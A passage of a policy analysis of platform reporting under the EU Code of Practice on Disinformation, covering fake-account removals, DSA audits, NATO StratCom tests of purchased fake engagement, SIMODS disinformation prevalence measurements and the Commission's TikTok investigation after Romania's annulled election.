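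Google Search reports 30,609 enforcement actions under its content policies and over 39 million domains affected by its action against spam. Both totals are worldwide because, according to Google, it moderates most prohibited content globally. That explains why removals are not assigned to individual countries, but not why Google gives no figures for the users who saw the results. The 30,609 actions also include removals of content that contradicts medical consensus, which need not involve fake accounts or coordination.

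Google also considers measuring prevalence "not feasible" for a search engine, because nobody knows in advance what users will search for. This argument is weak, because Google could examine a sample of past searches. It does something similar elsewhere in the same report, where it estimates that 0.125% of searches in the EU led to a notice about a lack of relevant results and breaks this figure down by member state. An estimate for manipulative websites would be rougher, because recognising them is harder than counting Google's own notices.

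Most of these gaps concern measures that the companies accepted. TikTok accepted all seven measures in the integrity chapter in its subscription form of January 2025. Meta lists all seven for Facebook and Instagram, and YouTube accepts them all too. Google Search leaves out only Measure 16.2, on known actors who move between platforms. Meta's report also covers Messenger and WhatsApp, but Meta doesn't list either under the three integrity commitments, so its figures in this chapter exclude manipulation through private messages.

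Much of the written material is old as well. YouTube and Google Search repeat most of their answers on integrity from the previous report, noting that there is "no new information to share now". Policies need not change every six months, and repeating an unchanged answer does no harm, but it means a new report contains less new information than its length suggests.

### Shared information without a common count

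In the second half of 2025, TikTok and Meta each removed a network that operated from Belarus and posted about Polish immigration policy. The two networks may have been parts of one operation, and one company's discovery may have helped the other. Neither company mentions the other's network in its report. SLI 16.1.1, which counts actions that result from shared information, could have clarified this.

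TikTok answers "N/A". Meta cites "technical limitations in attribution and aggregation" and promises to consider whether it can provide the figure in future. The difficulty is real, but Meta also states that many of its takedowns of coordinated networks result from shared information, so it should be able to give at least a minimum number.

YouTube reports figures from the Code's Rapid Response System, which fact-checkers and civil society organisations use around elections to alert platforms to urgent cases. YouTube received 31 notifications about the Irish presidential election and removed content or accounts in response to 7 of them. For the election in Moldova, which is outside the EU, it received 142 and acted on 56. It found no violation in the other cases, and it received no notifications for the Czech, Dutch or Portuguese elections. Unlike totals of removed accounts, these figures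 include the number of notifications received, but they do not show whether YouTube was right to reject the others.

### Takedowns reported after an election

Reports published every six months come too late for most decisions about an election. Romania held the first round of its presidential election on 24 November 2024. On 6 December its Constitutional Court annulled the vote, after the authorities released intelligence documents describing a coordinated campaign on TikTok for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The signatories' reports for that half-year came out on 25 March 2025, more than three months after the court's decision.

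Readers also cannot tell whether a Polish network that Meta removed in the second half of 2025 was active during that year's presidential election campaign. Meta removed 55 Facebook accounts, 36 pages, 23 groups and one Instagram account that criticised the mayor of Warsaw, Rafał Trzaskowski, and promoted the opposition party Law and Justice. Some of the fake accounts posed as left-wing users and others as right-wing ones so that they could join civic groups of different political leanings. Trzaskowski lost the election on 1 June, at least a month before the removal, and Meta doesn't state when the network began.

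Meta's summary is also more favourable than its figures. According to the summary, Meta removed the Polish and Belarusian campaigns before they could build "authentic audiences", yet about 49,000 accounts followed the Polish network's pages. Many of those followers may have been fake, but Meta does not estimate how many. The summary also mentions only one removed network, while the tables list two.

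Platforms publish some of this information sooner through their own channels. TikTok issues monthly reports on influence operations, Google publishes quarterly bulletins, and Meta described the Polish network in a threat report in December 2025. Meta also publishes technical details that other companies and researchers can use to look for the same networks. Investigators have good reason to wait before disclosing a network, since an early announcement could warn operators whose accounts they are still watching. But the reports under the Code could at least give the dates when a platform detected and removed each network. Regulators could then work out how long the network had been active and whether the platform had acted before people voted.

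## 2025 and 2026: Legal status, audits and outside tests

In October 2024 the signatories asked the European Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, to recognise the Code under the DSA. Both endorsed it on 13 February 2025, and the recognition took effect on 1 July. Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, describes the result as a co-regulatory instrument that is still voluntary, and any signatory may withdraw.

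An independent auditor now checks every year whether the very large platforms that remain signatories keep their commitments. The Code also serves as a benchmark for Article 35 of the DSA, on reducing systemic risks, so the Commission can compare what a platform does about fake accounts with what it promised in Commitment 14. The Commission cannot fine a platform just for breaking that promise. It would have to show that the platform had broken the DSA, and the broken promise could be part of its evidence.

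The DSA still binds X, but X left the Code in 2023, so it has no integrity commitments for an auditor to check. *Weekly Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, reports that German authorities identified a bot network on X in July 2026. The network spread invented stories about candidates in Saxony-Anhalt, using the logos of *Die Zeit* and other German media. The network's activity fits items 1 and 5 of the list of tactics, but X does not have to report it under the Code.

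### The first audits

No audit report on Commitments 14 to 16 appears to have been published by early December 2026. The DSA audits first cover the Code in their third cycle (2025–2026), according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The second cycle's reports came out in late November 2025, so the first results on the Code may be published soon.

The audits may also be incomplete. A separate code of conduct on hate speech became part of the audits a year earlier, and only five of the seven very large platforms that had signed it included the results. TikTok was one of the two that did not.

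DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on the DSA's risk duties (a "disclaimer of opinion") in four cases because the Commission was investigating the provider. TikTok's auditor could do the same, since the Commission is investigating how the company handled manipulation during an election.

DSA Observatory also found that almost every platform did well on a narrow, easily audited duty to keep documents. Measure 14.1 is also easy to check, because an auditor can quickly confirm that TikTok has a policy on fake accounts. An auditor would find it much harder to decide whether TikTok's ratio of removed accounts to users satisfies the prevalence indicator, because the Code prescribes neither a method nor a target.

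EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research organisation that has long doubted the value of a voluntary code, considers this a serious flaw. It argues that stopping ten harmful incidents is excellent if there were only ten, but much less impressive if there were a hundred. An auditor can confirm that a platform stopped ten incidents without learning how many there were in total.

### Buying fake likes to see what happens

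Outsiders can learn something about what platforms miss by buying fake engagement and tracking it. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has done this since 2019. The latest edition, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), reports tests of seven services between September and November 2025.

The researchers registered 28 fake accounts, four on each service, and published 126 non-political posts. They then paid ten commercial sellers €252 for engagement and received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. They identified 30,011 fake accounts behind this activity. The sellers delivered about 76.5% of the orders within 72 hours, down from 96% a year earlier. The researchers interpret slower delivery as a sign of better detection.

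| Service | Fake accounts removed after five weeks, 2025 | Fake engagement still online after four weeks, 2025 | Fake engagement still online after four weeks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70.35% | 99.32% |
| X | 82% | 43.41% | 61.91% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56.20% | 78.71% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | Not tested |
| Facebook | 39% | 79.40% | 93.48% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84.03% | 98.62% |
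| TikTok | 4% | 68.13% or 83.13% | 99.85% |

TikTok has two figures for 2025 because the study's table and text give different numbers. The study's summary also puts X's account removals at about half instead of 82%.

On average, the services removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, the highest rate in the series. But X and the Russian network VKontakte raised that average considerably. For Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, whose owners report under the Code, the average was 30%.

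A platform's count of closed accounts can overstate or understate how much manipulation it has undone. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place. On TikTok, at least a sixth of the engagement disappeared, but almost every account remained.

Five days after the researchers submitted user reports on a sample of the surviving accounts, no service had removed more than a quarter of them. X, which had done well without such reports, removed 2.5%.

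A further test covered advertising on five of the services. The researchers bought ready-made advertising accounts for Meta's services, TikTok and YouTube, and set one up on X. Ads costing €130 brought 206,234 views. The researchers also spent €121 on fake comments under the ads. Instagram let through more than three times the number ordered, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. Advertising matters because the platform itself distributes the message, so a manipulator doesn't need bots to spread it.

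Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues rank TikTok first on transparency. It publishes details of covert influence operations as well as removal totals, and it was the only company to discuss the results with the researchers. They found no new report from X, no figures from Meta on fake accounts on Instagram, and only partial figures from YouTube and Bluesky. But TikTok removed the smallest share of fake accounts, so a platform that reports well does not necessarily detect them well. When the researchers showed TikTok some of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts but not from the others. TikTok correctly pointed out that it had removed more fake engagement than the year before.

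### What a small purchase can establish

In the smaller 2024 edition, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) spent €58 on engagement from six sellers for 44 posts on six services. The services removed an average of 15% of the accounts that supplied it. The rise to 50.4% in the 2025 edition is too large to dismiss, but the 2025 researchers used more sellers and waited five weeks instead of four before checking the accounts. VKontakte's removal rate rose from 2% to 96%, which explains almost half of the increase across the six services covered by both tests.

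The sample is also weaker than its size suggests, because the 30,011 accounts came from only ten sellers, and a seller may create thousands of accounts in the same way. If X learns to recognise one seller's method, it can remove that whole batch at once, and the result then depends heavily on which sellers the researchers chose.

The test also cannot show how many fake accounts a platform stops at registration, because sellers can only offer accounts that got through. TikTok could remove two billion fake likes in six months and still miss nearly all the accounts in this test. The posts were non-political, so the test did not involve the specialist teams that investigate influence operations.

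Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk thought their 2024 purchase had probably escaped notice because it was small. This partly excuses the platforms, which have good reason to concentrate on bigger campaigns. But the researchers also point out that a manipulator can divide a big campaign into small orders from different sellers.

The experiment shows that anyone can buy fake engagement cheaply and that, on most services, most of it is still there a month later. On Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok, sellers' accounts from the 2025 sample also promoted political content praising China's armed forces.

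### Measuring false content across six platforms

Measuring prevalence requires a sample of what people see. SIMODS, a project led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, drew such samples in spring and October 2025. It covers Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* examined posts on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. The researchers searched for about 100 keywords in each language, half neutral and half ambiguous or typical of false claims, and found about 3.3 million posts. After a language model filtered out irrelevant material, they drew 500 posts per platform and country. They weighted the draw by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times more likely to be chosen than one with 10,000.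 Fact-checkers classified each post, and a second fact-checker independently reviewed a fifth of them.

The researchers calculated prevalence as follows:

- misleading posts ÷ (misleading + credible + unverifiable posts) × 100

TikTok had the highest share, 25.0% (95% confidence interval 22.6% to 27.5%). Facebook followed with 14.9%, YouTube with 12.3%, X with 10.6%, Instagram with 7.7% and LinkedIn with 1.0%. These are shares of posts on the chosen topics, so they do not show how much of each platform's total content is false.

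They are also weak evidence about fake accounts. The total counts false claims regardless of who posts them, so it includes a real person who sincerely claims that lemon "detoxifies the body" but not a bot network that reposts accurate news. On X, accounts that repeatedly shared false claims received about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with similar followings. Bought likes, X's algorithm or an unusually devoted audience could each cause such a gap.

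The results on AI relate more directly to Commitment 15 and item 7, manipulated media. AI-generated posts made up 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. Across all six platforms, only 16.5% of the misleading AI-generated posts had a visible label. TikTok's report counts the AI-generated and edited videos the company removed, and SIMODS gives an idea of what stayed up.

The project also shows how much outside researchers depend on the companies for data. Under the DSA's data access rules, Science Feedback asked all six platforms for 200,000 random posts per language. Only LinkedIn supplied them. TikTok and YouTube gave access to their data interfaces, and the researchers had to rely on search functions and commercial tools for the other three.

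### What a sound estimate needs

In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) used the spring data to calculate how much uncertainty keyword searches add to prevalence estimates. They repeatedly redrew the list of keywords at random, recalculated the result each time and also simulated the fact-checkers' mistakes. With sampling error alone, the range for prevalence on TikTok was 17.9% to 22.6%. Including keyword choice and fact-checkers' mistakes widened it to 14.8% to 26.9%.

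Most of the extra width in the ranges came from the keywords. Mistakes by fact-checkers mainly shifted the estimate itself, for example from 6.8% to 8.3% on YouTube. The researchers had keyword data only for TikTok, X and YouTube, so the narrower ranges for the other platforms don't mean those estimates are more certain.

This makes changes over time harder to interpret. TikTok's rise from about 20% in spring to 25% in October looks clear when only sampling error is considered, but 25% falls within the wider range for spring. Using the same keywords in both rounds would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the words people use change with the news.

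A platform could estimate its share of fake accounts without using keywords. It could draw a random sample from all its active accounts, have investigators examine each one, ask a second team to recheck some of them, and publish the result with a margin of error. Outsiders cannot do this because judging whether an account is fake often requires login and device data that only the platform holds.

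### Assessments of the platforms' reports

Amarasinghe and colleagues also write that 40% of reported actions have an unclear geographic scope and 68% lack outcome metrics. They attribute these figures to transparency reports under the DSA, but the figures predate that law. They come from Park and Culloty's *Beyond Performative Transparency* (2022), which examined 1,114 actions in 47 reports on COVID-19 disinformation. Six signatories submitted those reports under the 2018 Code between August 2020 and April 2021. The percentages help to explain why the 2022 Code has a template with country figures, but they don't measure how well platforms fill it in.

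EDMO's assessments add little on this chapter. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) covers Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok from January to June 2024. It mainly addresses transparency, media literacy and fact-checking, according to EDMO BELUX, the network's hub for Belgium and Luxembourg. EDMO (2025) summarised the findings as consistent gaps in transparency, independent oversight and measurable outcomes. This fits the gaps in the integrity figures, but it is a general assessment with no separate evidence on fake accounts. The Iberian hub's *Annual report on monitoring activities of the Code of Practice of Disinformation*, by Moreno Castro, Paisana and colleagues, covers Commitment 17, on media literacy.

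### Would more detail help manipulators?

Platforms have a good reason to withhold some information, because manipulators who know how platforms detect fake accounts can avoid detection. The Code's advertising chapter allows for this. In one of its questions, reproduced in Meta's report, signatories are asked to describe their detection tools without helping malicious actors evade them. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk suspect that platforms withhold such details for this reason.

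The argument holds for the signals that trigger an investigation or the number of identical posts that sets off a filter, but not for most of what is missing from the reports. Nobody could evade detection by knowing that fake accounts make up 3% of a service, or that a network's posts had 400,000 views before their removal. Even the date of a takedown tells the operators little, because they already know when they lost their accounts.

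Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a platform has accused the right people. Galantino (2023) argues in *How Will the EU Digital Services Act Affect the Regulation of Disinformation?* that the DSA entrenches the opacity of companies' investigations into coordinated inauthentic behaviour. This should worry people whether they think platforms remove too little or too much.

### The charge of censorship

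Critics in the second group include the US House Judiciary Committee under its chairman, Jim Jordan, which has attacked both the Code and the DSA. EDMO calls the charge of censorship "nonsense" and says platforms alone decide what to remove. EDMO is defending its own work, because its hubs send platforms notifications through the Rapid Response System.

EDMO's reply is formally correct, and YouTube did reject most of the notifications it received about the Irish and Moldovan elections. But a company that risks a fine under the DSA faces more pressure to remove posts than to keep them up. The Commission may hold it against the company if a manipulative post stays up, while the integrity chapter does not require the company to count lawful posts it removes by mistake. EDMO also concedes that confidentiality around the Task-force left room for "legitimate concerns" alongside lies. It now advises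 its hubs to publish their notifications and to report after each vote how platforms responded.

Within the integrity chapter, the critics' case is strongest against the rules on content. TikTok, for example, reports its ban on climate change denial under Commitment 14, and someone can break that ban by sincerely stating an opinion. The case is weak against the rules on fake accounts, because a firm that has 300 fake residents' accounts removed can still argue against a tram line under its own name or an honest pseudonym.

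Several tactics lie between these two. Party volunteers often agree on a hashtag, post it at the same hour and aim their message at worried pensioners. To an outside observer this looks like items 6, 9 and 10, but it is a violation only if it involves deception.

A case from Malta's May 2026 election shows how hard deception can be to prove. EDMO's hub there investigated "Operation Apostle", a group of websites and Facebook pages that appeared shortly before the vote, praised the governing Labour Party and attacked the opposition. New partisan websites are normal in an election campaign, so the better evidence of deception was that the network bought advertisements under obscure payment identities and attracted suspicious engagement. The investigators still could not prove who was behind it. A platform could demand to know who was paying for the ads without threatening lawful campaigning,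 as it would if it acted on the partisan content alone.

Such judgements are becoming more difficult. In a chapter of the 2025 StratCom study, Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, describes accounts that use AI to write fitting comments under journalists' and influencers' posts instead of repeating one another's slogans. As fake accounts come to resemble ordinary users, platforms that try to catch more fake accounts are likely to act against more ordinary users by mistake.

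### DSA cases

The European Commission opened its investigation into TikTok after the first round of Romania's annulled 2024 election, when the Romanian authorities passed on information about disinformation campaigns and bots. Almost two years later the case was still open, and the Commission was asking TikTok for more evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). The Commission could fine TikTok up to 6% of its turnover. Costache (2026), in *Comisia Europeană continuă ancheta împotriva TikTok după alegerile prezidențiale din noiembrie 2024*, describes the case as ongoing, although some coverage in October 2026 gave the impression that it was new. The Commission does not appear to have reached a decision by early December.

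On 6 November 2026, EU regulators accused TikTok of breaking the rules on online content through its "rabbit hole" effect (Sîrbu, 2026, *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”*). This accusation is separate from the matter of the Romanian election.

The Romanian case does not fully test the Code's new status, because the election took place more than seven months before the Code became a benchmark. The Commission can still examine whether TikTok adequately assessed and reduced the risk of manipulation, as the DSA already required in 2024. It does not have to prove that bots changed the result, which researchers consider hard to show.
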